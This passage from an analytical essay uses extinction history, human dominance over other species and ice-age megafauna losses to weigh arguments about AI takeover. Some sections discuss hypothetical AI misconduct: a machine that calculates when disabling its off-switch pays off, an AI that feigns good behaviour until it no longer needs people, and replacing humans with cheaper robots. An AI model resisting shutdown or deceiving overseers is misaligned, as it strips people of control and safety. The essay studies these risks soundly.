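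The list of routes is useful and the argument about resources is serious, but the comparison with oxygen is weaker than it looks. People need plants, yet they often clear forests, because needing plants in general doesn't protect any particular forest. An AI that needed people to run its power stations would have a reason to keep enough engineers alive and working, but not to keep everyone else alive or to leave the engineers in charge. The image of nature as a web with no top has a similar weakness, because dependence within a web can be very lopsided. The frogs in a marsh depend on the farmer's decision about drainage far more than the farmer depends on the frogs.

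### What happened in the Late Devonian

The geologist Thomas Algeo has argued for decades that trees killed much of the life in the Devonian seas. According to an outline of the hypothesis from the University of Cincinnati, where he works, early land plants had shallow roots and stayed close to water. Trees such as *Archaeopteris*, which grew up to 30 metres tall, had deep, spreading roots and moved into the bare interiors of the continents. There the roots broke rock down into soil and released phosphorus, a nutrient that rivers carried to shallow seas. Algae flourished on it, and when they died, their decay used up the oxygen in the water and animals on the sea floor suffocated. The breakdown of rock also took carbon dioxide out of the air, which would have cooled the planet.

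Smart, Filippelli and colleagues (2022), in *Enhanced terrestrial nutrient release during the Devonian emergence and expansion of forests*, looked for the beginning of this chain in the beds of ancient lakes and a river at five sites in Scotland, Orkney and East Greenland. They found that the land lost phosphorus at about the time early trees appeared. The losses fell close to several extinctions, including both pulses of the large one at the end of the Frasnian, the stage of the Late Devonian that closed 372 million years ago. This is good evidence that the loss of phosphorus coincided with the spread of trees, but weaker evidence of its effect on the sea, since a match in timing doesn't establish a cause. *Linking Mass Extinctions to the Expansion and Radiation of Land Plants*, a summary from the Geological Society of America, also notes that all the sites lie in one geographic region.

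Geochemists have since used a computer model to scale the Greenland record up to the whole planet. In the model, the extra phosphorus removed oxygen from large parts of the ocean and the climate cooled, as the real climate seems to have done. Volcanic eruptions large enough to have the same effect on the ocean would have caused more than 4°C of warming, which fits the rock record poorly. But the largest release of phosphorus in Greenland came halfway through the second pulse of extinction, too late to have started it. The modellers concluded that trees and volcanoes probably both contributed and that neither was the sole cause.

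Lu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Massive wildfires followed oceanic anoxic events during the Late Devonian*, sampled a layer of shale in Tennessee at one-centimetre intervals and found that traces of fire increased only after the loss of oxygen in the sea had peaked. This is evidence against the suggestion by some geologists that forest fires caused the loss by stripping the land and washing nutrients into the sea. Lu, Sun and colleagues think the fires could increase only once oxygen had built up in the air. They also report that forests of *Archaeopteris* became more dominant during and after the crisis, in which the reefs collapsed.

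Even the term "mass extinction" is disputed. Stigall (2012), in *Speciation collapse and invasive species dynamics during the Late Devonian “Mass Extinction”*, argues that the main change was a shortage of new species, and that existing ones did not die out unusually fast. Suppose a sea with 100 species normally loses 20 and gains 20 over some period. If it loses 22 and gains 5, only 83 are left, although the rate of loss has barely risen. Stigall attributes the shortage to invasions. Rising seas joined separate basins, and hardy species that could live almost anywhere spread through them. New species usually form when a barrier splits a population, and constant movement between basins prevented that. The invaders probably also displaced native species with narrower needs. Many of the invaders were brachiopods, shelled animals that look like clams and have very simple nervous systems.

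Richards and colleagues are therefore justified in calling plants a suspected cause, but their figure of three-quarters is less well supported. Smart and colleagues cite a loss of about 60 percent of marine genera (groups of related species), while Scientific American gives more than half of all species and Discover magazine gives at least 70 percent.

This uncertainty doesn't help the history claim, because intelligence plays no part in any of the candidate causes (trees, volcanoes, cooling water and invading shellfish). One event can't settle what caused most extinctions, but anyone who thinks intelligence usually decides them would have to explain why it was irrelevant to one of the largest. If trees were the cause, the case also counts against the extermination claim, because the less intelligent side harmed the more intelligent one. Chimpanzees and elephants, which have never wiped out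 mice or moths, are better evidence against that claim, since the tree case is still compatible with intelligent species tending to exterminate others when they get the chance.

The Devonian case doesn't refute the mercy claim, because no Devonian animal had a large advantage in intelligence over everything else, and trees have no goals for anyone to be at the mercy of. But it doesn't support the claim either, so any support has to come from the human case.

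### The undergraduate's answers

The Dartmouth student who replied to Richards and colleagues gave up the history claim and defended something close to the mercy claim. He argued that the gap between humans and other animals is so wide that we are already superintelligent compared with them. He guessed that a species 5, 100 or even 500 percent more intelligent than rhinos could not have brought them near extinction. Those percentages are meaningless, because nobody has a scale that gives a person's intelligence as a multiple of a rhino's. Without them, his argument is that only humans have crossed some threshold.

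He also offered the cane toad as an example of a species with an advantage that upsets the balance of nature. Its poisonous skin kills predators that have not evolved to cope with it. This example is weak support for his argument because the toad's advantage is poison, which fits Richards and colleagues' view that traits other than intelligence can determine who dies. He also names no species that the toad has driven extinct, and people have moved the toads all over the planet, as Gizmodo points out in an article on invasive species. The example does show that a single one-sided advantage can do great damage in a place where nothing has adapted to it, but this falls well short of establishing the mercy claim.

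His remark about the Devonian is weaker still. He wrote that new species of fish overhunted their prey and wiped out many others, but geologists who study the period attribute the extinctions to other causes. According to a 2022 news item in the University of Cincinnati's *Discover*, Algeo named cooling and the loss of oxygen in the sea as the two leading theories, and thought both may have played a part.

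His argument about AI's need for people is stronger. He accepts that AI could not maintain itself today, when people still operate the power stations and chip factories it depends on, but points out that this may not last. Competing countries have a reason to give AI more authority over their infrastructure, because whoever does so first may gain a military or economic advantage. He adds that people could lose control of the future while machines still needed them, and survive as a resource. Mutualism would not prevent this, since a relationship can benefit both sides while one of them makes all the decisions. He and Richards and colleagues agree that full automation would change the situation, but disagree about whether people would use the checkpoints on the way there.

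He compares an AI to an employee who fakes enthusiasm for the job but cares only about the salary. A checkpoint is useful only if people can tell what they are looking at, and an AI that behaved well until it no longer needed them would pass every inspection. This is a fair objection to relying on checkpoints. His conclusion that humanity would have almost no chance is much less well supported. He assumes a superintelligence that prefers a world without humans, so his argument can't be used to estimate how likely one is to exist. He also admits that he can't describe the plan it would follow.

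### Four conditions for extinction

Competition, hunting and habitat damage can cause extinction, but they don't explain why a species that could wipe out another often doesn't. One agent or species can end another only if four conditions all hold at the same time and continue to hold until the last victim is dead.

1. There is a goal conflict or a harmful side effect, so that something the stronger side wants or does harms the weaker.
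2. The stronger side has the means to do this harm everywhere the weaker side lives, faster than the victims can escape, adapt or breed.
3. It has no need for the victims.
4. Nothing restrains it, whether concern for the victims, a law, the expense of the effort or the fear of retaliation.

If Algeo is right, Devonian trees met all four conditions without intelligence. The harmful side effect was runoff from their soils, and there was enough of it to reach the reefs. The forests did not depend on corals, and the trees had no way to limit the harm they caused.

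Intelligence mostly affects the means available for reaching a goal. A bulldozer, for example, lets a person destroy in an afternoon what would take weeks with a spade. Intelligence can also remove the need for others, as when engineers built tractors and farmers no longer had to keep horses for ploughing. It can either encourage restraint or help people get around it. Hunters who understand breeding seasons can see that killing the whole herd this year means hunger next year, and may stop in time, but a poacher can use the same understanding to evade the game warden.

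Torres (2017), in *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously*, uses a standard example in this debate, in which people want to build a suburb on land where ants want to build colonies. The builders have bulldozers, don't need the ants and feel no obligation to them, so the ants die even though nobody hates them. Torres concludes that a superintelligence with values even slightly different from ours could end humanity for the same reason.

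The example illustrates harm without malice well, but the construction kills only one ant colony. The species survives in the next field because the builders wanted only one plot. If that hillside had been the species' only home, the same bulldozer would have made it extinct. Humans are in some ways more like ants with only one hillside, since nearly all of us live on the surface of a single planet. Even so, to make us extinct, an AI's projects would need to take over the whole planet, or at least the parts that feed us, and a slight difference in values doesn't guarantee that.

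Torres argues that slight differences matter because human values are fragile, in the way a phone number is. Dialling nine digits out of ten correctly doesn't connect you to someone who is 90 percent like the person you wanted. But many things tolerate small errors, such as a dinner, which is usually edible if the cook gets nine ingredients out of ten right. Much of the disagreement about extinction is about which comparison better fits an AI whose goals are nearly what its makers intended, and the phone number analogy alone doesn't show which.

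Farm animals differ from the ants on one condition, which is that people need them. A farmer plans to have his chickens killed, so his interests conflict with theirs about as sharply as possible. He has all the means he needs and often little restraint. There are still billions of chickens because people need them, but need protects only what the stronger side finds useful. People bred cattle from the aurochs, a wild ox, and kept the cattle while the aurochs died out.

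Being useful to a more capable species can keep a species alive without keeping its members safe. Chickens are very successful as a species because they are useful to humans, but a hen in a small cage has no control over its life. Some domestic animals do better, and a well-fed house cat may be happier than its wild relatives. Owners still decide how both animals live, so humans in either position would have lost control without going extinct.

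### Whether an AI would need a drive to dominate

In Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argue that people who fear an AI takeover confuse intelligence with a desire to rule. They say that intelligence, like horns or sharp claws, helps an animal survive but doesn't create an urge to dominate. Animals want to survive because natural selection gave them that instinct, but AI systems have not gone through natural selection, so their intelligence "can serve whatever goals we set for it".

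Zador and LeCun think people miss this because we descend from primates among whom intelligence helped individuals to climb the social ladder. If we had descended from elephants or orangutans, we might associate intelligence with cooperation. Female Asian elephants live in close groups with no clear hierarchy, while the males, who are no more intelligent, often fight for dominance because only the strongest mate. Female orangutans do not seek dominance either. Zador and LeCun conclude that seeking dominance is tied more to testosterone than to intelligence, and add that the people who seek power are rarely the cleverest. The psychologist Steven Pinker had similarly written in 2015 that "being smart is not the same as wanting something", a passage that Torres quotes.

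This is a good argument against anyone who expects a machine to become ambitious merely by becoming clever. It is weaker against the mercy claim, in which intelligence is already a means and the goals are left open. The evidence from elephants also concerns rank within a species, but the issue here is how one kind of agent treats another. An elephant with no interest in rank will still push over a tree that has a nest in it, just as the builders bulldozed the ants without seeking status among them.

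The usual reply is that an agent needs no drive to dominate, because resources and freedom from interference help with most goals. Carlsmith's argument about power rests on this idea, and the decision theory used for the hunters can make it exact. Let A be the set of actions now available to an agent and B a larger set that contains all of A. Then

max over c in B of E[w(c, s)] ≥ max over c in A of E[w(c, s)]

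An agent that chooses well never does worse with more options, because it can ignore the extra ones. More money, energy or access gives it more options, while being switched off leaves it with none. This holds whatever the agent's goal is, whether curing malaria or making paperclips.

The symbol ≥ allows the two sides to be equal, and often they are. A chess program that needs to find one winning move gains nothing from a second power station. The inequality also leaves out the effort and risk of getting the extra options. Suppose a machine's only goal is to finish copying a library, and it has a 90 percent chance of doing so if it lets people switch it off. Successfully disabling the switch would raise that chance to 99 percent. If there were a 20 percent risk that people would catch it trying and shut it down for good, its chance of finishing would be 0.8 × 0.99, or about 79 percent, so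 it would do better to leave the switch alone. With a 5 percent risk, its chance would be about 94 percent, and disabling the switch would be the better plan. The two plans are equally good at a risk of about 9 percent.

The machine has the same goal in both cases, and it never wants to dominate anybody. The cases differ in how likely the machine is to succeed if it acts against people, and greater capability would raise that chance. This is the best answer to Zador and LeCun, because it explains how a machine that was harmless while weak could become dangerous when strong without acquiring any new desire. It also means that good behaviour from a weak system is limited evidence about how a stronger one would behave.

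The calculation assumes that the machine cares only about the library, plans ahead, and understands the switch. If it were built to value human permission strongly enough as well, it would leave the switch alone at any level of risk. LeCun has since written that people will design AI to be like a brilliant member of staff with no wish for the boss's job. If engineers can do that reliably, the argument about power loses most of its force. The dispute is therefore about whether they can, and the example of elephants provides little evidence on that question.

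### Trade, avoidance and indifference

Even when goals conflict and one side is much stronger, extermination is only one possible outcome. Gelada monkeys in Ethiopia let wolves wander among their young, which would be easy prey. Zoologists suspect that the monkeys help the wolves find rodents and that the wolves keep other predators away. People could do terrible damage to bees but want them for pollination, and they ignore most of the plankton in the sea. Swimmers and jellyfish sometimes hurt each other, and swimmers mostly respond by swimming somewhere else. Criminal gangs with strong reasons to destroy their rivals often divide up a city instead, because even a small gang can do a lot of damage in a war.

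Some critics infer from such cases that an AI with goals unlike ours would probably trade with us, avoid us or ignore us. They accept that greater capability would make it easier to eliminate people, but argue that it would also make it easier to cooperate with them or work around them. A superintelligence that wanted more electricity might find a new source and leave the existing power stations to us. People can't hire ants to inspect the inside of a pipe, because they can't communicate with them, but an AI could easily tell a person what it wanted and what it would pay.

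These cases refute the assumption that different goals lead straight to war, but they are much less useful for estimating how likely a catastrophe is. Most pairs of species don't exterminate each other because they have nothing to fight over. The relevant cases are those in which a far stronger side wants the land or energy that the weaker side lives on. Indifference doesn't protect the weaker side there, since indifference is what kills the ants. Avoidance depends on having somewhere else to go, and a swimmer can leave the sea to the jellyfish because she lives on land. The critics also assume too quickly that greater capability leaves the odds unchanged. It may make both elimination and cooperation easier, but not necessarily equally.

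Trade may stop protecting people once an AI can get the same work done with less energy. Suppose an AI uses 10 units of energy a year to support a group of people, and their work is worth 15 units to it. The AI gains 5 units a year by keeping them. If it then builds robots that do the same work for 6 units, replacing the people saves it 4 units a year. Greater capability makes such robots more likely, so it may reduce the AI's need for people. It may also reduce the AI's fear of retaliation, because a stronger agent has less to fear from the people it displaces. The people might still survive if the AI cared about them or had no use for the energy they consumed.

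## Ecological records: how far humans dominate other species, and which they have driven extinct

Only humans have a wide enough lead over other animals to test the mercy claim, so the test depends on how much power people have over other species and how they have used it. Ecologists have tried to measure that power by estimating the total mass of the world's animals and how much plant growth people take, mapping the land people use, and comparing human hunters with other predators. Humans look overwhelmingly dominant on some of these measures and insignificant on others.

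### Weighing the mammals

Biomass, the combined weight of every member of a group, allows a fairer comparison than a headcount, in which a mouse and an elephant both count as one. Greenspoon, Krieger and colleagues (2023), in *The global biomass of wild mammals*, estimated that the world's livestock weigh about 630 million tonnes, people about 390 million, wild sea mammals about 40 million, and wild land mammals about 20 million, or 3 kilograms for each person alive. People and their livestock therefore account for about 94 percent of the weight of all mammals.

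Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world’s mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025) explains that the figures for people and livestock come from multiplying headcounts by average weights. The roughly 7.95 billion people alive in 2021 averaged 50 kilograms, children included, for a total of just under 400 million tonnes. For livestock, the researchers used United Nations headcounts and typical weights in each region. Wild mammals are much harder to estimate, because worldwide counts exist for only about 6 percent of land species. The researchers used a statistical model for the rest, but the counted species make up most of the weight, so the missing counts affect the total less than the 6 percent figure suggests.

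Greenspoon and colleagues estimate that wild land mammals weigh 13 to 38 million tonnes in total and sea mammals 20 to 80 million. Even at the top of both ranges, wild mammals would make up only about a tenth of the total mass of mammals. The comparison for birds is less certain. Poultry outweigh wild birds in both available estimates, but the wild birds' share is 14 percent in one and 44 percent in the other.

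The same laboratory later traced the mammal totals back to 1850. According to the Weizmann Institute of Science's *Humanity Rises as Wildlife Recedes* (2025), wild mammals then weighed about 200 million tonnes, more than three times what they weigh now. The total weight of sea mammals has since fallen from about 130 million tonnes to 40 million, mainly because of industrial hunting in the mid-twentieth century. The combined weight of people and their livestock has grown from about 200 million tonnes to more than a billion. Our World in Data warns that the older figures for wild animals are highly uncertain.

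Extinction statistics can hide the scale of ecological change (Daily Maverick, 2025). Industrial whalers killed most of the world's great whales without driving any species of them extinct. Commercial hunting of great whales has been illegal for about forty years, but their numbers have only partly recovered.

Estimates for the time before people spread around the world are rougher still. Bar-On, Phillips and Milo (2018), in *The biomass distribution on Earth*, reported that wild land mammals once weighed about seven times what they do now. The estimate for the earlier period comes from the palaeontologist Anthony Barnosky, who said he had used the inputs he thought most reasonable. *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* criticizes journalists and campaigners for ignoring how uncertain this estimate is, and suggests it may be too low. If it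 is, people have increased the total weight of mammals by less than Bar-On and colleagues thought, and wild mammals have declined by more.

### Land and plant growth

In *A global land-use data cube 1992–2020*, Matej, Weidinger and colleagues (2025) combined satellite maps with national farming statistics to map how people use land, at a resolution of about one square kilometre. For 2020, they classed 36 percent of the land as grazing, 15 percent as forestry, 12 percent as cropland, just over 1 percent as built-up and the remaining 36 percent as wilderness.

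These figures probably overstate how much land people use, because they count any land without another obvious use, such as thinly wooded savannah, as grazing land. But people have also taken the better land. Much of the wilderness is barren or under snow, and it accounts for only about a quarter of the plant growth that the land could support.

A map of land use doesn't show how heavily people use it. For that, ecologists work with net primary production (NPP), the plant matter that grows in a year after the plants have used some of their energy to stay alive. The human appropriation of it, HANPP, is

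HANPP = NPP_pot − NPP_eco

where NPP_pot is what would grow in today's climate if nobody used the land, and NPP_eco is what remains for other species after the harvest. In 2020 the first was about 62.3 billion tonnes of carbon and the second about 50.6 billion. People therefore took or prevented 11.7 billion tonnes of growth, or 19 percent. The share was 68 percent on cropland and 15 percent on grazing land, and it ranged from 13 percent in Russia and Central Asia to 36 percent in the rest of Europe.

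Nobody can observe how much would grow on a planet without people, so NPP_pot comes from a computer model of vegetation. Most of these models give totals of around 60 billion tonnes, but one gives 78 billion. The harvest figures come from official statistics, which Matej and colleagues adjusted to include the roots, straw and branches that people kill but don't use.

HANPP also measures something slightly different from control. Irrigation and fertilizer can make a field grow more than the wild vegetation it replaced, and the formula counts the extra growth as a reduction in human appropriation. On the world's cropland, this effect amounts to about 0.9 billion tonnes of carbon a year. Yet a farmer who irrigates and fertilizes a maize field has more control over what lives there than a farmer who grazes a few goats on a hillside has over what lives on the hillside.

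Krausmann (2013) estimated that the human share of plant growth rose from 13 percent in 1910 to 25 percent in 2005. The methods behind these figures and the lower one for 2020 differ, and some earlier estimates include plants destroyed in fires that people light, so the lower figure doesn't mean that people have given land back.

A newer measure multiplies each species' biomass by the distance it travels in a year. The Weizmann Institute of Science reports that, on this measure, humans move about 40 times as much as all wild land mammals, birds and arthropods (insects, spiders and their relatives) combined. Human walking alone is about six times the animals' total. *Human biomass movement exceeds the biomass movement of all land animals combined* gives an uncertainty of about threefold for wild land animals, so better data would probably still show humans ahead on walking alone. Biomass movement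 indicates activity, but showing how human travel affects other species requires further evidence.

### People as predators

Darimont, Fox and colleagues (2015), in *The Unique Ecology of Human Predators*, collected 2,125 estimates of the share of a wild population that hunters, fishers or other predators kill each year. People killed adult prey at up to 14 times the typical rate of other predators, and they took especially large shares of fish and land carnivore populations. Most other predators take many young animals, which are easier to catch and fairly quick for the population to replace, while people take many more of the adults that would have bred. With a net or a rifle, catching a large adult is hardly more dangerous than catching a small one.

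These rates describe exploited populations that researchers have studied, so they don't apply to wildlife in general. Darimont, Cooke and colleagues (2023), in *Humanity's diverse predatory niche and its ecological consequences*, reviewed conservation records for about 47,000 vertebrate species. People use about 15,000 of them, and this use threatens almost 40 percent of those. Over areas of similar size, people exploit up to 300 times as many species as comparable predators do. "Predation" here includes capturing live animals, such as parrots for the pet trade, which also removes them from the wild.

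Spiders kill roughly as much prey by weight as humans do. *An estimated 400–800 million tons of prey are annually killed* gets the figure in its title from a rough calculation based on 65 measurements of the weight of spiders per square metre in forest, grassland, desert and other habitats. Even if the estimate is several times too high, spiders kill an enormous number of insects. Human hunters stand out for how many kinds of animal they can pursue and how large a share of a population they can take. Fishing fleets, for example, have emptied one fishery and then moved to the next.

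### Where human power runs out

Humans make up about one part in 9,000 of life on Earth by weight. Bar-On and colleagues estimate the total at about 550 billion tonnes of carbon, of which plants make up 450 billion, bacteria 70 billion and humans 0.06 billion. One species of Antarctic krill weighs about as much as all humans, and so do the world's termites. Some of these estimates are very uncertain, and the one for bacteria could be wrong by a factor of ten, but no plausible correction would make humans a large share of the total.

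Humans' small share of the world's biomass is good evidence that we have not replaced nature, but weaker evidence against our ecological dominance, because a small group can have large effects. Bar-On and colleagues cite evidence that the total weight of plants has roughly halved since before civilization, even though plants still outweigh people by more than 7,000 to one.

Pests are a more serious problem for the claim. People have wanted to be rid of rats for thousands of years, and they have poison and traps and understand very well how rats breed. Yet *Biotic and abiotic factors predicting the global distribution and population density* lists the house mouse and the brown rat among the few mammals that live almost everywhere. Wild pigs have the widest range of any large mammal apart from humans, largely because people carried them to other continents, where they now ruin crops and spread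 disease. Conservationists can clear rats from an island by dropping enough bait, as they did on South Georgia in the South Atlantic, but nobody knows how to clear them from a continent.

Malaria, which some mosquitoes carry, still kills around 600,000 people a year, most of them young children in Africa. People have a strong motive to wipe out the mosquitoes that carry it and hardly need them, but they lack the means. They can't reach every puddle where the insects breed, or kill them faster than they multiply and evolve resistance to insecticides. That may change, since geneticists have wiped out caged populations of a malaria mosquito with a gene that spreads through the population and leaves the females sterile.

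People have eradicated two diseases, smallpox and rinderpest. Smallpox killed around 300 million people in the twentieth century. Health workers found each outbreak and vaccinated everyone nearby, so the virus had no one new to infect. The last natural case was in Somalia in 1977. Rinderpest, a virus that killed cattle and buffalo, was eliminated in much the same way, and the United Nations announced its end in 2011.

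Both viruses had weaknesses that most pathogens lack. Smallpox infected only people, it left a visible rash, and one vaccination gave long protection. Rinderpest could infect wild animals but did not last long among them once cattle were immune. Influenza lives in wild birds and changes from year to year, so the same methods would not eradicate it. Even smallpox is not quite extinct. It now exists only in frozen stocks at one laboratory in the United States and another in Russia, which governments have decided not to destroy.

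The record supports the view that large animals that breed slowly and are easy to find are at our mercy, along with a few viruses that happened to be vulnerable, but that rats, mosquitoes and most germs are not. This is despite the gap in intelligence being far larger between people and mosquitoes than between people and rhinos. The student who replied to Richards and colleagues made a broader claim, that nearly all other species are at our mercy apart from some that we depend on.

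### The large mammals of the ice age

About 130,000 years ago, huge mammals, including giant ground sloths and relatives of elephants, lived on most continents. Ritchie (2021) counts more than 178 large species that have since disappeared, and notes that probably fewer than 5 million people were alive at the time. Bar-On and colleagues say that about half of all land mammal species over 40 kilograms went extinct between roughly 50,000 and 3,000 years ago. The largest species suffered the heaviest losses. Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues (2024) report in their review, *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions*, that of the 57 species of plant-eaters weighing a tonne or more that existed 50,000 years ago, 11 remain.

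The main suspected causes of the extinctions of large animals are people and the climate, which changed sharply as the last ice age ended. The timing gives some support to the view that people were responsible. Australia lost most of its giant animals in the millennia after people arrived, at least 50,000 years ago, while the Americas kept theirs until much later. Ground sloths on Caribbean islands outlived their mainland relatives by thousands of years and vanished around the time people reached the islands. A change in the global climate would not obviously have spared the islands. In New Zealand, the moa, which were giant flightless birds, died out within about two centuries of the first settlers' arrival.

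The cause of extinctions in North America is harder to determine, because many of its large mammals disappeared about 13,000 years ago, when the climate was changing fast and people were spreading across the continent. Fossil footprints in New Mexico suggest that some people were there at least 21,000 years ago. If so, humans and mammoths shared the continent for thousands of years, and the older theory that newly arrived hunters killed off the large mammals within a few centuries is probably wrong.

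Sandom, Faurby and colleagues (2014), in *Global late Quaternary megafauna extinctions linked to humans, not climate change*, compared each present-day country's losses of large mammals with how much its climate had changed and how long humans or their relatives had lived there. Africa, where animals evolved alongside our ancestors, lost the smallest share, while Australia and the Americas, where modern humans were the first to arrive, lost the most. Climate change had at most a weak effect, and only in Eurasia.

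This design can partly separate the effect of people from that of climate, because the climate changed a lot in some places where few species died out. But countries on one continent share most of their animals and much of their human history, so the comparison has far fewer independent cases than countries. Anything else that set Africa apart could also produce part of the pattern.

In *The past and future human impact on mammalian diversity*, Andermann, Faurby and colleagues (2020) estimated how the extinction rate of mammals had changed over 126,000 years and tested which other records would have predicted it. The size of the human population predicted past extinctions with 96 percent accuracy, while climate did no better than chance. However, the estimates of ancient populations are rough, and two quantities that both rise over a long period tend to correlate even if neither causes the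 other. A global average for climate could also miss a drought that caused extinctions in one region.

Svenning and colleagues compare the end of the last ice age with the ends of earlier ones, which brought similar swings in climate but did not remove so many large animals on so many continents. If climate was the main cause, something must have been different about the last swing, and the obvious candidate is that people had spread. This argument holds only if the earlier swings were equally harsh everywhere, which is hard to check region by region. Svenning also worked on the 2014 study, so the two are not fully independent.

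Stewart, Carleton and Groucutt (2021) reached the opposite conclusion for North America in *Climate change, not human population growth, correlates with Late Quaternary megafauna declines in North America*. They used the number of radiocarbon-dated remains from each period as a rough guide to how many people and large animals were alive, and allowed for errors in the dates. The animals declined when temperatures fell, and their numbers had no consistent link to those of people.

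This method follows changes over time within one continent, which a map of total losses can't show. But it assumes that the number of dated remains rises and falls with the living population, and a cold, dry century may preserve more or fewer bones regardless of how many animals there were. It also tests whether more people meant fewer animals, but a small, steady number of hunters could have been enough to wipe out a species. Suppose a herd of 10,000 slow-breeding animals grows by 3 percent a year without hunting, and hunters kill 5 percent. The herd then shrinks by about 2 percent a year, and after 350 years fewer than ten animals remain. The number of hunters doesn't have to grow for this to happen, but they do have to keep killing the same share as the animals become rare. That is plausible if they live mainly on other prey and kill the rare animal whenever they meet it.

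On this evidence, people were most likely the main cause of the extinctions worldwide, with climate contributing in some regions, perhaps a good deal in North America. None of the four studies can show how people caused them, because hunting, fire and the removal of other animals' prey would leave much the same geographic pattern.

### Grizzlies, rhinos and mountain gorillas

More recent cases have an advantage over the fossils, which is that people wrote down what they were trying to do.

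Perhaps 10,000 grizzly bears lived in California before the gold rush of 1849. Ranchers believed that grizzlies killed large numbers of cattle and sheep, and used repeating rifles, steel traps and strychnine to get rid of the bears. A hunter shot the last confirmed grizzly in the state in 1922, and the last reported sighting was in 1924.

The ranchers' belief was partly wrong. Mychajliw and colleagues (2024), in *Coupled social and ecological change drove the historical extinction of the California grizzly bear*, analysed the chemistry of old bones and pelts to find out what the bears had eaten. Meat from land animals made up less than 10 percent of their food before Europeans arrived and at most 26 percent afterwards. Some bears did take livestock, so the goal conflict was real, but the bears were also killed for much that they hadn't done. People were intelligent enough to exterminate them,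 and did so without finding out whether it was necessary.

Around Yellowstone, grizzlies of the same species had dwindled to fewer than 200 by 1975, when the federal government gave them legal protection. Americans could easily have killed the rest, since they had helicopters and much better rifles than in 1922, as well as radio collars to find the bears. Instead, they used the collars to monitor the population, which has now grown to about a thousand.

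Poachers killed the western black rhino for its horn, which buyers in Yemen had made into dagger handles and buyers elsewhere in Asia used as medicine. The horn is made of keratin, the protein in fingernails. A 2006 survey in Cameroon found no survivors, and the International Union for Conservation of Nature declared the subspecies extinct in 2011.

The southern white rhino came just as close to extinction. By the end of the nineteenth century hunters had reduced it to fewer than a hundred animals, nearly all in one corner of South Africa. Officials protected the survivors, and from the 1960s rangers shot rhinos with tranquillizer darts and moved them to new reserves. By about 2012 there were more than 20,000. People protected the rhinos partly out of kindness and partly because landowners could earn money from tourists and trophy hunters. Poachers have since reduced the number again by killing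 rhinos for their horns, and in some parks rangers track the same animals as the poachers in order to guard them.

People have wanted different things for rhinos, so it is misleading to speak of what "humanity" wants. Some people tried to protect the western black rhino while others hunted it, but its protectors had less money and fewer guards in the places that mattered. Arguments from human treatment of animals to AI should take this into account, since many AI systems might disagree in similar ways about people. That would help people only if the systems on their side were strong enough and in the right places.

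Mountain gorillas live in two patches of forest in Rwanda, Uganda and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. By 1981, poaching and farming had reduced the population in the larger patch, in the Virunga mountains, to about 250. Surveys published in 2018 and 2019 counted 604 gorillas in the Virungas and 459 in and around Bwindi, the other forest, for a total of 1,063. The population recovered because people began removing snares and charging tourists high fees to see the gorillas, not because the gorillas became better at avoiding snares.

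Robbins, Gray and colleagues (2011), in *Extreme conservation leads to recovery of the Virunga mountain gorillas*, came unusually close to isolating the effect of human effort by comparing gorilla groups that were used to people with groups that were not. All the groups lived in patrolled parks, but those used to people also had guards with them all day and vets who treated their injuries and infections. These groups grew by 4.1 percent a year, while the others shrank by 0.7 percent. Conservationists had not chosen the groups at random, so some of the difference may come from where they lived, but a gap that large is hard to explain without the guards and vets.

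The same human capability has both shrunk the gorilla population and helped it grow within a single lifetime. Russell's gorilla problem remains, because the gorillas have no more say over the forest now than they did when their numbers were falling.

Protection seems to matter for whole communities of animals too. *Reconstructing the degree of mammal defaunation throughout the Caatinga* compared the mammals now living at 73 sites in the dry forests of north-eastern Brazil with those that probably lived there before. For each site, it added up the typical body weight of every species present. The average total fell from about 390 kilograms to 90, mainly because the largest species had disappeared, and the sites with the highest totals today were in protected areas. Some of those areas may have kept their animals because few people wanted the land, so the comparison can't show how much of the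 difference is due to protection.

### What else could explain human dominance

These records describe what people did, but none measures the thinking behind it. Humans differ from other animals in intelligence, but also in their numbers, their hands that can throw a spear, their use of fire, and their cooperation in large groups of strangers. Every human population in the records has all of these traits, so comparing populations cannot separate the effect of one trait from the effects of the others.

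Numbers alone do not explain human dominance well. Termites and krill each have about the same total mass as humans, but neither dominates other species as humans do. People also did great damage when there were few of them, if fewer than 5 million wiped out most of the world's largest animals. Numbers matter more for the present, because it takes billions of people to eat the produce of so much farmland. But the population reached billions partly because people invented farming.

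Fire and weapons are harder to dismiss. A person without a spear or a torch is little danger to a mammoth, and a poacher with a rifle needs very little insight into rhinos. Intelligence may deserve credit for the rifle, but the extinction of a rhino species is not evidence that it does. The poacher inherited the rifle from generations of other people's work and could not have designed it himself. The rhinos would have died whether those people were geniuses or had made a long series of small improvements.

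The growth in people and livestock since 1850 makes the problem clearer, because nobody thinks human brains changed much in that time. Our World in Data attributes the growth to fossil fuels, synthetic fertilizer, better crops and the clearing of land for livestock. Intelligence may well have been necessary for all of these, but it can't explain on its own why human dominance grew so quickly after 1850, because people had already been about as intelligent for thousands of generations.

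## Fossils and brain sizes: does intelligence protect the species that has it

A species can have great power over its surroundings without lasting long. Horseshoe crabs control almost nothing, yet animals much like them lived 450 million years ago, while people have existed for only about 300,000 years. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (Klotz, 2026) uses comparisons like this to argue that nobody has established whether general intelligence helps a species survive on evolutionary timescales. Klotz thinks it may do more harm than good, though he doesn't claim to have shown this.

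Klotz accepts that humans are ecologically dominant and that intelligence makes them very powerful. But he distinguishes a trait's instrumental value (its usefulness as a means to various ends) from its survival value (its contribution to keeping the species in existence). A rifle helps a hunter shoot the last deer in the valley, but it won't feed his village the following winter. Klotz thinks people overrate intelligence because they judge success by technology and control over nature, which intelligence is good at producing. He suggests that a cheetah able to reason about evolution might overrate speed in the same way. He would rather judge a trait by how long the species that have it last, because that standard applies equally well to bacteria and people.

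### Old lineages and a young species

Cyanobacteria, which live by photosynthesis, have existed for roughly 3 billion years. Klotz also lists nautiloids (shelled relatives of the squid) at about 500 million years, sharks at over 400 million and crocodilians at about 250 million. None of these has anything close to general intelligence, so a lineage can last without it.

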